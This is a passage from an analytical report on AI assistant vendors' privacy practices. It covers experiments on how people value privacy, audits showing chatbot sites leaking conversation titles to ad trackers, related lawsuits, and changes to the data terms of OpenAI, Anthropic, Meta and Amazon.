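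This is the best evidence here that a market could reward careful companies, but the sample was small and selective. Tsai and colleagues recruited until they had 48 complete responses, 16 in each group, and had screened out the 12.5% of volunteers who saw little privacy risk in online shopping. The sums were also tiny. An extra 59 cents shows that people noticed the rating, but it is weak evidence of how much money or convenience they would give up for privacy. In the screening survey, volunteers rated the importance of price at 5.6 out of 6 on average and privacy policies at 4.3, about the same as shipping speed and website design.

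The ratings also came from the shops' own privacy policies. They covered questions such as whether a shop shared financial details or let customers leave its mailing lists, but not how well it protected card numbers from thieves. So shoppers rewarded promises about how data would be collected and used, and a shop with an excellent policy would have done just as well even if its security were poor.

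Buyers seem to overlook differences in privacy when nobody points them out. Cofone describes an experiment with two otherwise identical shops, one of which asked for more sensitive information. Most people bought from whichever was cheaper, and when the prices were equal they showed no preference. Someone choosing an agent today is more like these buyers than those in Tsai's study, because the products differ in many other ways and no independent privacy rating appears beside the download button.

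Knowing how a vendor makes money might put some people off. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* found that people were reluctant to share data when they had in mind that the recipient could profit from it in a secondary market. Neither fear that more parties would see the data nor a difference in perceived risk explained the reluctance. This gives data-dependent vendors a reason not to draw attention to their business model.

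### How the starting point changes the price

Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) showed in *What Is Privacy Worth?* that how much people will pay for privacy depends on how they are asked. Their assistants approached women entering two clothes shops in a mall near Pittsburgh, and 349 took part. Each got a gift card for completing a short survey. The choice was always between a $10 card that would not link purchases to the shopper's name and a $12 card that would.

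Some women received a $10 anonymous card first and could swap it for a $12 card that was not anonymous, and 52.1% kept the anonymous card. Others received the $12 card first and could swap it for the anonymous one, but only 9.7% did, although both groups were choosing between the same two cards. A third group chose between the cards without being given one first. In that group, 42.2% picked the anonymous card when its description came first and 26.7% when it came second, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In a control group, where the anonymous card was also worth more, 95.7% took it, so the shoppers had understood the task.

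People therefore seem to defend privacy they believe they already have, and to pay little for privacy they lack. Cofone puts the ratio between the two valuations in this study at 5.47, compared with a usual ratio of about 2.92 for other goods. Acquisti and colleagues suggest that this could become a cycle, in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less, give away more data, and then feel they have even less privacy.

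The study covered only women at one mall, who were choosing whether to let researchers see their purchases for a difference of $2. Its finding about defaults generalizes better than its dollar values. A vendor that trains on conversations unless the user objects puts users in the position of the women who were given the $12 card, who had to act to get more privacy. If the vendor asked permission first, the same users would probably choose differently.

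The same sensitivity appears outside the laboratory with cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking. In the field experiment in *Designing Consent*, users accepted all cookies more than half of the time even when the banner did not steer them. Putting an option behind extra clicks moved users strongly towards easier options. Many closed the banner without choosing anything, which left the default in place.

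### The dispute over the "privacy paradox"

Researchers call the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do the privacy paradox. Cofone recounts an early example in which nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% then agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card. Such results have at least three possible interpretations, with different implications for the claim that vendors under-invest.

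If people are indifferent to privacy, their survey answers tell us little and their behaviour shows how much they value it. Solove (2021) notes that people who hold this view often argue for less regulation. On this view, a vendor that spends little on privacy may be giving its users what they want, although it may still harm people who never chose the product. Others argue that behaviour is a poor measure of preferences because biases and manipulation distort it.

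Solove rejects the shared premise that choices in experiments show how much people value privacy in general. The experiments observe decisions about particular data in a particular setting, whereas the surveys ask about general attitudes, and Solove calls it "a leap in logic" to get from one to the other. For example, it would be odd to infer a student's view on medical records from a decision to trade a friend's email address for pizza. The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it also means that the choices of Tsai's shoppers don't prove that the public values privacy.

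Cofone accepts that the behaviour is real and considers two possible causes, temptation and uncertainty. People may want to protect their data but give in when offered a reward, or they may be unable to weigh the risk because they don't know what will happen to the data. People who expect to be tempted should pay to commit to the private option early, while people who are uncertain should pay to keep the choice open until they learn more.

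To tell them apart, Cofone offered 357 people in the United States a Starbucks voucher worth $7 if they let a promotional website publish their name and favourite drink, and $5 if they did not. They could decide at once, or wait a week for an email with more details about the website. All vouchers arrived at the same time. Waiting cut the value of both vouchers by $1 in one group, and deciding at once cut it by $1 in another.

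| Group | Private voucher at once | Disclosure voucher at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (119 people) | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs $1 (118) | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding at once costs $1 (120) | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone interprets the jump from 22% to 61% as a preference for flexibility, and so as evidence for uncertainty. But people in that group who waited also got a voucher worth $1 more, so anyone who wanted the larger sum had a reason to wait. The choices of people who gave up money are better evidence. Seventeen of 118 paid $1 to keep the choice open, and 12 of 120 paid $1 to lock in the private voucher. The difference favors Cofone's interpretation but could be due to chance, and Cofone concedes that the numbers are small. The data were also chosen to be harmless. The experiment makes uncertainty a plausible explanation but does not rule out temptation, or indifference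 to whether strangers know one's coffee order.

A third possible explanation is resignation. Users may care about privacy, know roughly what happens to their data, and see no point in refusing. Resignation would follow from the vicious circle that Acquisti and colleagues describe, and from the model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which other people's data already reveals information about a person. None of these experiments measured resignation directly, so they don't show how common it is.

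Indifferent, uncertain and resigned users all stay, so which of the three readings is right makes little difference to a vendor deciding what to spend this year. It matters more for choosing remedies. Clear ratings or better disclosure would help uncertain users but not indifferent ones, and would help resigned users only if a better product existed and switching to it made a difference. Cofone favours transparency together with a right to have data deleted later, so that people can change their minds once they learn more. The right to deletion is weaker with agents, because deleting data does not retrieve an address that the agent has already sent to a stranger.

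### What people let an agent share

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI agents rather than shops. The researchers asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant; two responses were invalid. Each participant picked the tools and data the assistant would need for five requests, then made permission decisions on 20 more, in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each item of data they could answer "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share". In a quarter of the permission questions, the assistant also asked for data the task did not require.

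No participant gave the right permission every time, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of items. Only 3.0% never shared unnecessary data, and only 8.9% never withheld data the task needed. Oversharing was the more frequent error, and 90% of participants shared too much on at least 15.4% of the requests they saw.

Participants were more careful with data that sounds dangerous than with data that sounds technical. They withheld Social Security numbers in about 46% of cases, even where the task called for them. But they unnecessarily shared the name of an online workspace in 88.9% of cases, probably because they could not tell whether the assistant needed it. Participants shared items they wrongly believed were necessary about 78% of the time, and they still shared items they had correctly judged unnecessary in more than a third of cases.

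Participants were probably more careful than usual, because the researchers primed them with questions about privacy at the start and each permission question included a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much. People using an assistant in a hurry get no such preparation. On the other hand, the data and the assistant were imaginary, so a wrong answer had no consequences for participants. *Comparing Hypothetical and Realistic Privacy Valuations*, by Tan, Sharif and colleagues, cites earlier work on how hard it is to learn what people value from hypothetical choices. The permission study probably measures confusion better than it measures preferences.

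Users become warier when an agent visibly overreaches, which gives some hope for market discipline. When the assistant asked for unnecessary data, the share of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%, and more people used "never share". This would put pressure on vendors only when users notice the mistakes, and the participants missed many.

Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict each person's decisions, so that an agent could stop asking. It combined a language model that read the person's earlier choices with a method that used the choices of similar people, and it was right 85.1% of the time. When limited to its most confident predictions, it was right 94.4% of the time but covered about a quarter of requests. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no record of a person's choices, and a record of one to four requests added 10.8 percentage points.

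A program that always shared would have been right about 69% of the time, because users allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions. That is more accurate than the model without the user's history. The full model also wrongly shared about 15% of the items that users had said never to share. It did worst on some of the most sensitive data, with 59.1% accuracy on payment details, though most of its errors there were refusals to share. A system that predicts what people would choose also learns their habit of sharing too much, whereas least privilege would require judging what data the task needs.

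### Permission requests and daily use

The reason to automate permissions is that people tire of granting them. Approving every item an agent needs for an errand can take as much effort as doing the errand. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites research on earlier kinds of software in which users overwhelmed by prompts granted more permissions than they should have. Wu and colleagues cite similar problems on phones, and a study of voice assistants whose users wanted control but disliked frequent interruptions. These findings come from other software, but they seem likely to hold for agents, which ask more often and about less familiar things. How quickly users of agents stop reading the requests would have to be measured separately.

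In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most either often asked the user for approval or let an AI reviewer approve actions, with little explanation of how it decided. In the mode that let ChatGPT control a remote browser, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the browser. Users who want fewer interruptions therefore have to accept a check they cannot inspect, and either way they learn little about how careful the vendor is.

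These experiments are limited evidence about agents because each involved a single decision over a small sum, such as a gift card, a bitcoin wallet or a pack of batteries, whereas people may use an assistant every day. Daily use could make people respond either more or less to weak privacy. It gives them more chances to catch mistakes, which Wu's participants did respond to. A leak of their messages would also hurt them far more than a leak of their purchases. But repeated use also builds habit and makes leaving harder. In Wu's study, people who knew AI better and used it more were also more willing to share data with it, although this correlation may arise because people who like sharing data take up AI sooner.

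None of these experiments required participants to give up a working assistant that already stored their calendar and their relatives' birthdays. The experiments also didn't track a company's customers after a breach, which is when customers usually learn that its protection was weak.

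## Measurements of data practices in apps and AI assistants

If users seldom notice weak privacy, vendors have considerable freedom in how they handle data. Researchers can observe part of what vendors do by counting the permissions a product requests, recording the traffic it sends and checking the settings it offers. Phone apps allow the closest comparison of similar products that earn money in different ways, because developers who sell an app usually also offer a free version.

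### Free and paid phone apps

Android apps must declare their permissions, such as the right to read contacts or location, so researchers can count them across a whole app store. *Regulating AI* (2019) counted them for about 1.1 million apps in Google's store, 86% of them free. Free apps requested 6.4 permissions on average and paid apps 3.8. Free apps requested more both among apps with at least one sensitive permission and among those with none.

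Free apps might request more permissions simply because they do different things. A messenger, for example, needs the user's contacts. To account for this, Kummer and Schulte (2019), in *When Private Information Settles the Bill*, used data on 300,000 apps from 2012 and 2014, tracking changes between the two years and comparing "twin" pairs of apps. Cheaper apps still used more of the permissions that expose private information. They describe this as a trade, in which developers charge less in return for greater access to personal information. The strength of the link between price and permissions depended on the app's category, intended users and earlier success.

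They also found that, for a given price and set of functions, apps with sensitive permissions were in less demand. Some real users therefore did react to privacy, which the shop experiments could only suggest. Google's store helped them by listing each app's permissions in a standard form. AI agents have no such common list, so their users are less likely to react in the same way.

Free apps also added permissions after release more often than paid apps. *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (2016) reports that 4.8% of the free apps in a random sample of 20,000 apps did so, against 2.1% of the paid ones. The paper suggests that advertising code in free apps may have needed the extra permissions, but it did not test this.

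*Comprehension of Ads-supported and Paid Android Applications* (2017) examined 40 apps and found that paid apps required fewer permissions than ad-supported ones. The paid versions usually had no additional functions, so different features are unlikely to explain the gap. But developers sometimes left advertising networks in the paid versions. A sample of 40 apps is too small to show how common this was, but the finding casts doubt on the idea that paying for an app avoids data collection.

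These studies support the critics on access, since cheaper apps requested more permissions. This finding may not carry over fully to agents. A free torch app has no use for a contact list, so a request for one is a good sign that somebody wants the data. An agent needs the inbox and calendar to do its job, and a vendor funded by subscriptions would request them too. Permissions also show only what a product may read. Researchers have to monitor network traffic to learn what a vendor collects or passes on.

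### What AI chat sites send to other companies

Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, recorded the traffic of 20 popular chatbots. They opened a new account on each and typed "pregnancy test near me", a query involving both health and location. They then searched the traffic for the question and the user's name and email address, including encoded copies. Seventeen of the chatbots sent information to at least one outside company, and the traffic reached 47 outside companies in total. Fifteen sent out the conversation's web address or identifier. An identifier doesn't reveal what the user wrote, but it lets the recipient recognise the conversation later.

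Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn shared the most conversation content with other companies. They use Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what visitors see on a site so that its owner can study how they use it. Clarity received the user's question and readable parts of the chatbot's answer. When Genspark displayed a map of nearby shops, it also sent Google the user's full question in the web address used to request the map.

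Some sites sent email addresses in hashed form, as fixed strings of characters computed from the addresses. Hashing gives users limited protection because the same address produces the same string everywhere, so a company that receives it from two sites can match the visits. Perplexity sent a hashed address to Singular, and SeaArt sent one to TikTok.

Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 42 chat sites in May 2026, 17 of them built for education, health or legal questions. They asked more than one question and moved between conversations, as ordinary users do, and looked for traffic to trackers, code from companies such as Google and Meta that measures visits and the effect of advertising. Twenty-one sites sent trackers the title of a conversation, and nine sent the user's question word for word. On 15 sites, a single company received both the conversation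 and the user's email address. On eight of those, the researchers saw the two arrive together or with a shared identifier.

The specialised sites were no safer. Eight of the 17 sent out conversation titles and five sent out questions. When the researchers told the health sites about anxiety and trouble sleeping, trackers received those words verbatim. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the conversation's title and the user's email address together in one request to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

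Most of these leaks happen because trackers routinely read the titles of web pages. On a shopping site, the title might be "Men's Running Shoes". A chat site gives each conversation its own page, with a title that summarises the user's question, so the same tracking picks up a summary of someone's medical worry. You.com put the question itself in the page's address, where any tracker could read it. Bekos and colleagues retested nine of the leaking sites, and all nine sent out a title when the user returned to an earlier conversation. Tests that ask a single question, like the one by Jazlan and colleagues, miss these leaks.

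Traffic shows what a vendor's site sent, but not why the vendor allowed it or how much it spends on security. Some of the leaks may have come from carelessness. Several of the leaking sites stated in their privacy notices that they did not sell or share user data for targeted advertising, but advertising trackers on those sites collected conversation titles. Bekos and colleagues think the vendors may not have fully accounted for what the trackers gather. After the researchers notified the vendors, TheLawGPT stopped its leak by changing one tracker's configuration. ChatGPT and Grok had also sent conversation titles to trackers, and both removed the trackers during the study.

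Leaving open a leak that a vendor could close by changing a setting is a fair example of under-investment, but it is weaker evidence that revenue from data was the reason. These vendors sent their users' conversations to Google and Meta, and neither study reports that they earned anything by it. Websites commonly install such trackers to see how people use the site and whether advertisements for it bring in customers. A vendor that earns all its revenue from subscriptions has the same reason to install them, because it has to find subscribers.

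Seven of the 20 chatbots offered a private or temporary mode. In that mode, the seven contacted only three outside companies in total, and Jazlan and colleagues found no content or user identity reaching any of them. The chatbots still answered the question, which shows that the sharing was avoidable. The vendors had built a version that exposed much less but left users to find it. Most conversations will probably take place in the normal mode, because defaults strongly affect what people choose, as the gift-card experiment by Acquisti and colleagues showed.

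A user would have learned little about these flows from the privacy policies. All 20 policies disclosed that the vendor might collect data for purposes such as analytics or advertising. Eight described the recipients only by type, without naming any of the companies that Jazlan and colleagues saw in the traffic. ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark named some recipients but not Microsoft Clarity, the one that received readable conversations. Claude and OpenRouter listed a broad set of recipients and described what each kind received. Tsai's shoppers paid a premium for good privacy policies, but that premium is useful only if the policies are accurate.

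*Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (IMDEA Networks, 2026) describes a study of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity that found weak access control as well as data sharing. Grok and Perplexity sent trackers the web addresses of conversations, and in some cases anyone with the address could open the chat. Grok also placed message text in the preview data of its pages, where TikTok's tracker collected it. Declining optional cookies helped in some cases but not all.

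The blogger ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, objects that the researchers framed their findings too dramatically, since they had no evidence that any tracker company had read a conversation. On ndurner's reading, only Grok and some configurations of Perplexity exposed web addresses that could open a chat, so ChatGPT and Claude did not belong in the same warning. The objection is fair about the addresses for those two products. But it doesn't cover the conversation titles that Bekos and colleagues saw leaving ChatGPT, because a title discloses a chat's subject even if no one opens the chat.

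### The lawsuits over ChatGPT and Perplexity

Users have taken some of these practices to court. On 5 May 2026 Saje Lim, a California resident, sued OpenAI for allegedly passing ChatGPT queries and identifying information to Meta and Google through tracking code, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026). Lim withdrew the suit on 13 May but kept the right to file again. The same day, another Californian, Amargo Couture, who had used ChatGPT to research health and financial matters, filed a similar case in the federal court for the Southern District of California on behalf of everyone in the United States who had typed queries into the site. The central allegation, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims*, is that the code sent conversation topics, email addresses and persistent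 identifiers to the two companies in real time and without consent.

These are allegations, and OpenAI had not publicly responded to them by 15 May, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Class action lawsuit allegedly accuses OpenAI of sharing ChatGPT user data* (2026). Measurements by Bekos and colleagues from the same month support part of the complaint. The researchers saw ChatGPT's site send conversation titles to Meta and the user's email address to Google. They did not see it send the full question to either company, and neither company received both the title and the email address.

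The difference could matter in court. In *When a user communicated with ChatGPT*, a blog post on the Lim case, p4sc4l argues that the claim depends on proof that the trackers received the user's words or something meaningful derived from them, not just generic analytics data. An automatically written title that summarises the question seems closer to the user's words than a visit count does. Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie request during their tests, so their results do not show whether a user had agreed to the sharing.

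Perplexity faced a similar suit a few weeks earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that trackers gave Meta and Google full access to users' conversations. According to ndurner, Perplexity appears to have removed one of Meta's trackers in April, and its site was not among those that Bekos and colleagues found leaking in May. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the threat of a court case prompted the company to act.

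### What agents and their tools pass on

Chat sites can leak what users type, but agents can also leak what they read, which fewer studies have measured. The closest products with a longer record are AI browser assistants, extensions that can read and summarise whatever page a person has open. An assistant open on a bank's website or a patient portal has access to far more than a chatbot does. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) audited such assistants for Google Chrome, including Merlin, which had about a million users. According to Jazlan and colleagues, it found that the assistants shared web page content, users' prompts and identifiers with outside trackers. Bekos and colleagues add that the extensions could pass on text that people had typed into forms.

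Tools built by other companies also leak user data. OpenAI lets outside developers build customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and connect them to their own services through add-ons called Actions. Jazlan and colleagues describe two audits of these tools, which found that some Actions collected data that OpenAI's rules prohibit and some could track a person from one GPT to another. Only 5.8% of Actions disclosed their data collection in a privacy policy. In more than 37% of GPTs, the auditors could not match the data sent to any proper disclosure. Yang and Iqbal cite measurements showing that users' data reached outside services even when the language model only relayed messages and did not need the data.

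These developers did not follow OpenAI's rules, so the weakness was in enforcement. A platform with thousands of add-ons benefits from their variety but has to pay to check them, while users bear much of the harm from a bad one. This is true whatever the platform's source of revenue.

Agents also overshare when no outside company is seeking the data. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) tested five leading models on 300 ordinary tasks in ten purpose-built phone apps, which recorded what the agent typed into each field. The most persistent failure was filling in optional personal details that the task did not require. No model was best at both finishing tasks and respecting privacy, and judging the two together changed the ranking. The paper attributes the failures to agents being too helpful. A model that learns to complete forms fully will do so whether its vendor sells advertising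 or subscriptions.

In *AudAgent*, Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025) built a program that checks an agent's data handling against the stated privacy policy as the agent works. They ran it on agents built with common developer frameworks. Many of the privacy policies had no explicit safeguards for highly sensitive data such as Social Security numbers. Many agents, including some that ran on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, did not refuse to send such numbers through a third-party tool. The three model developers earn money in different ways, but their models had the same gap. The test shows what the models permit in agents that others build, so it is weak evidence about the safeguards in the vendors' own consumer products.

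### The controls that vendors offer

Another way to audit a vendor is to list what it lets users switch off. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* covers 30 assistants and agent-building platforms from 18 companies, including ChatGPT, Meta AI and OpenAI's Dots agents. In October 2026 its researchers collected privacy policies, help pages and developer documents, and found 788 documented controls. They used a language model to find candidate pages, then checked every page themselves. The table shows some of the main types of control. Its totals vary because some controls don't apply to every product.

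| Control | Products that offer it |
|---|---|
| Delete data | 27 of 30 |
| Limit which apps, sites and files an agent can reach | 21 of 28 |
| Require approval before the agent acts | 19 of 28 |
| Opt out of model training | 18 of 29 |
| Opt out of sale or sharing of data for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Opt out of use for analytics or product improvement | 7 of 29 |
| Opt out of review by human staff | 6 of 30 |

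Apart from deletion, the most common controls govern what the agent can access and do. Controls over what the vendor does with the data are rarer. This fits the critics' claim that vendors protect their own use of data, but there are possible innocent explanations too. Every vendor wants limits on an agent's actions because they also prevent mistakes that would embarrass the vendor. An opt-out may be missing because a company that never shares data for advertising has less reason to offer one.

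Users often could not tell what a control's default setting was. Companies stated it for only 40% of the documented controls and for 19% of the opt-outs that people must request from the company. Some controls were also weaker than their names suggest. Anthropic kept "incognito" chats with Claude for 30 days, Google kept temporary chats with Gemini for 72 hours, and Perplexity kept incognito threads for 24 hours. The audit covers only what companies document, so it cannot show whether the controls work. The researchers also worked only from the United States and may have missed controls offered elsewhere.

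Agents may also share a user's data without passing on which uses the user refused. They increasingly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and to one another through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Of the 22 companies in the original sample, 16 used MCP in their own products and five used A2A. Neither protocol has a field for privacy preferences. If a person tells a travel assistant not to share data for advertising, the assistant has no standard way to tell the hotel's agent. Google, which sells advertising, created A2A, and Anthropic, which doesn't, created MCP, so the omission isn't limited to companies that sell advertising.

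The researchers then built eight small prototypes that carried a privacy preference in a general-purpose part of each message. In four of them, including a trip planner and an email editor, the user got the same result with the privacy settings on or off. Restricting agents did lower their success in the *GapLeak* experiments, but those defences limited what an agent could use during a task, while the prototypes mostly limited what companies kept afterwards. Cutting data collection may therefore reduce an agent's usefulness much less than cutting its access to data. In one prototype, publishers that honoured the preference stopped logging an agent's visits, but the company running the agent's middleware kept almost the same log as before.

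### Whether ad-funded assistants do worse

Some of the audited products can be sorted by their connection to advertising. The table leaves out smaller products whose revenue mix is unclear.

| Product | Link to advertising | Reached outside companies, April 2026 (Jazlan and colleagues) | Title or question reached trackers, May 2026 (Bekos and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Shows ads | Conversation identifier | Title |
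| Microsoft Copilot | Shows ads | Conversation address and identifier | None found |
| Gemini | Owner sells ads | Nothing | None found |
| Meta AI | Owner sells ads | Nothing | None found |
| Duck.ai | Owner sells search ads | Nothing | None found |
| Claude | No ads; sells subscriptions and business access | Name, email and a keyword from the page title | None found |

At face value, the table is evidence against the critics' argument. Three products whose owners sell advertising contacted no outside companies, while Claude sent its users' names and email addresses to Intercom, which supplies its customer-support window.

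The comparison makes the advertising companies look better than they should, though, because they are the outside companies that receive data in everyone else's results. Google received more than 40% of the tracker traffic from the 25 general-purpose sites that Bekos and colleagues tested. Gemini sent Google Analytics a page title containing a word from the user's question. Jazlan and colleagues did not count this as sharing, because Google owns both services, but they did count it when Kimi's title reached Google. A vendor with its own advertising network can learn everything about a conversation without sending it to another company. Duck.ai is an exception to any simple rule about advertising companies. Its owner, DuckDuckGo, sells advertising on its search engine, yet it removes users' IP addresses before forwarding their questions to the companies that run the models.

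Among the remaining sites, size may matter more than revenue. On the specialised sites, which Bekos and colleagues describe as smaller tools, 39.7% of requests went to trackers, compared with 22% on the general-purpose ones. SeaArt, an image-generation site, contacted 13 advertising companies in a single session. A small vendor is more likely to install ready-made analytics and less likely to employ someone to check what the code collects. The traffic results therefore can't separate the effect of a vendor's revenue from the effect of its size.

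The audit of controls also shows no clear difference in privacy between assistants that show advertisements and those that do not. ChatGPT and Copilot, which show advertisements, had 48 and 49 documented controls, compared with 38 for Claude and nine for DeepSeek, but a larger number may only mean that a product has more features to switch off. Retention does not follow the source of revenue, since Google deleted temporary chats sooner than Anthropic did. The sample is also too small to divide into groups. Even for all 29 products, the 95% confidence interval for the share with an advertising opt-out runs from about 31% to 66%.

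Nobody has yet made this comparison properly for AI assistants. Bekos and colleagues used only free accounts, so their data can't show whether paying changes what trackers receive, even for a single vendor. For phone apps, Han, Reyes and colleagues (2019) compared 5,877 pairs of free and paid apps from Google's store in *The Price is (not) Right*. They extracted the permissions and outside companies' code from each version, and ran the apps to compare what they sent over the network. Researchers could do the same with AI assistants by opening free and paid accounts with each vendor and giving both the same tasks. This would still not compare vendors that have different revenue models.

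Network tests would also miss what happens after data reaches the vendor. Microsoft Copilot sent its Clarity recordings to one of its own addresses, and ChatGPT sent data for outside analytics services to chatgpt.com. Researchers testing from a browser can see such data arrive, but not whether the vendor forwards it, trains a model on it or adds it to an advertising profile. The effort a vendor puts into protecting data is even harder to observe. Measuring it would take security budgets, the results of outside attack tests or records of breaches, which none of these audits collected.

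## Decisions by agent vendors on access, data use and security

Vendors' published terms cover some of what traffic tests miss. When a vendor changes its terms, it usually gives a date and a reason, and outsiders can often work out what it stood to gain. Since 2024, several vendors have widened their use of consumers' data. They have accepted tighter limits mainly when business customers wanted them or the public complained.

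### Amazon removes a setting from its Echo speakers

In March 2025 Amazon emailed some owners of its Echo smart speakers that it would end a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" on 28 March. With this setting, available on three Echo models in the United States, the speaker turned speech into text itself, so Amazon's servers received the text but not the recording. Amazon said it was ending the setting because it was adding generative AI features that relied on its cloud. A month earlier it had announced Alexa+, a version of its voice assistant that can book and buy things, at $19.99 a month or free with a Prime membership.

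Amazon moved the affected customers to a setting under which it deletes recordings after processing them, so the change increased the data Amazon receives more than the data it stores. Amazon told reporters that fewer than 0.03% of customers had used the old setting, but this is weak evidence that customers did not care about it, because the setting was off by default and most Echo models never had it.

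The technical reason is plausible for Alexa+, since a small speaker cannot run a large language model, but it does not explain why people with no interest in Alexa+ lost a setting that already worked for simpler requests. Maintaining two systems costs money, and the few people who used the setting had already bought their speakers, so Amazon had little to lose by dropping it.

### Consumer chats as training data and advertising data

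Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, but it too has widened its use of consumers' data. Until August 2025 it did not normally train models on consumers' chats. On 28 August it announced that it would train on new chats and coding sessions from its free, Pro and Max plans unless users opted out. Existing users had until 28 September, later extended to 8 October, to choose. The notice had a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch already set to allow training. Anthropic would keep chats for five years if the user allowed training and for 30 days if not.

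Anthropic said that the data would improve its safety systems and its models' skills, such as coding. It also had a commercial reason, since rivals were already training on consumer chats. It excluded business, government and education accounts. It also excluded files that its assistant Claude reads through a connected service such as Google Drive, unless their contents end up in the chat. The exclusion of connected files matters for agents, which get much of their data through such services.

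Charging for a product doesn't remove a vendor's interest in data. The source of the vendor's revenue may have more influence on what it does with the data after collecting it. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising, saying that advertisers' interests would conflict with users'.

Meta, which sells advertising, announced on 1 October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics for advertising, and it initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Users elsewhere could refuse only by not using the AI features.

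According to Gizmodo's *Meta's New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads*, Meta's policy already allowed it to collect users' conversations with its AI, and the new version changed what it could do with them. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in platforms' terms, reports in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's policy no longer describes the information used to decide which ads to show, lists the factors that shape a person's feed, or links to tools for managing them. The project's *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* found that Instagram's policy had also dropped its description of how ads are chosen. Meta therefore told users less about how it targets ads just as it gained a much more personal source of data for targeting them.

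OpenAI adopted advertising later. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising "a last resort". Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots*, published later that year, in November, noted that OpenAI had said it was not then interested in putting advertisements in ChatGPT. The charity advised readers to take this "with a pinch of salt", because Facebook and Instagram had also begun without advertising and OpenAI had hired a former head of Google's search advertising.

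On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements for adults in the United States on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. It said the advertisements would be separate from answers, would not influence them, and would not appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics. Advertisers would not see conversations, and OpenAI would never sell them users' data. Users could turn off personalisation, and the more expensive plans would have no advertisements. OpenAI argued that the revenue would let more people use ChatGPT without paying.

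These limits keep conversations from advertisers but not from OpenAI's own advertising system. When the test began on 9 February, OpenAI said it would match advertisements to the topic of the conversation and, for users who allowed personalisation, to past chats. The promise also depended on how carefully OpenAI ran its website, as shown by a leak of conversation titles that Bekos and colleagues measured three months later.

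Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the week the test began and explained why in an essay for the New York Times. Hitzig's concern was that relying on advertising revenue would give OpenAI a growing incentive to override its own rules, and the essay pointed to Facebook's early promises of user control as a precedent. People had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and beliefs partly because they thought it had no other agenda. Hitzig did not consider advertising immoral and expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules.

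Hitzig suggested three alternatives: profits from business customers could pay for free access, an independent body could make binding decisions about the use of data, or a trust could control the data on users' behalf. The last two would take the decision away from the vendor, which OpenAI's published limits do not do. Hitzig was making a forecast and did not allege that OpenAI had broken any of its rules. But OpenAI's reversal on advertising does show how quickly a company can abandon a stated position when it needs revenue.

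### The terms of Muse and Dots

Meta introduced Muse on 8 September 2026 as a "secure, private personal AI agent" and gave it stricter terms than its older assistant, Meta AI. Muse's paid plans cost $20 and $100 a month, and it carries no advertising (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). Meta promises to keep conversations with Muse, but not those with Meta AI, away from its advertising systems. In its disclosure for the Meta AI app, Meta lists improving its products "including ads" among its uses of data. According to its notice for Meta AI on Quest headsets, Meta stores transcripts of voice requests by default for purposes that include training.

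Meta thus made different promises about two of its assistants. A likely reason is that Muse needs a user's email and payment card to be useful, so people have to trust it more. In a video quoted by ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had designed Muse for privacy and security "to make sure you can tell Muse what matters to you". By this account, protection encourages people to share more. The model by Fainmesser and colleagues predicts that more protection goes with more data.

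Constantin calls the advertising promise "a policy rather than a property of the system". Meta can read what is in a user's workspace until it releases the encrypted version it has promised, so users must trust it to keep the advertising promise. It could also change its terms, as it did for Meta AI. The promise covers conversations, but an agent leaves other records too. If Muse visits a shop's website, the shop may record the visit with the same kinds of trackers that researchers found on chat sites.

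OpenAI's agents, called Dots, also run on their own cloud computers. Users can stop Dots and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but this does not automatically delete what the agent has already received, according to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. They can ask OpenAI to show, correct or delete their personal information, although their rights depend on where they live. Meta lets Muse users delete their message history and other information, and warns that Muse may "make mistakes or take unexpected actions".

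### Better terms for business customers

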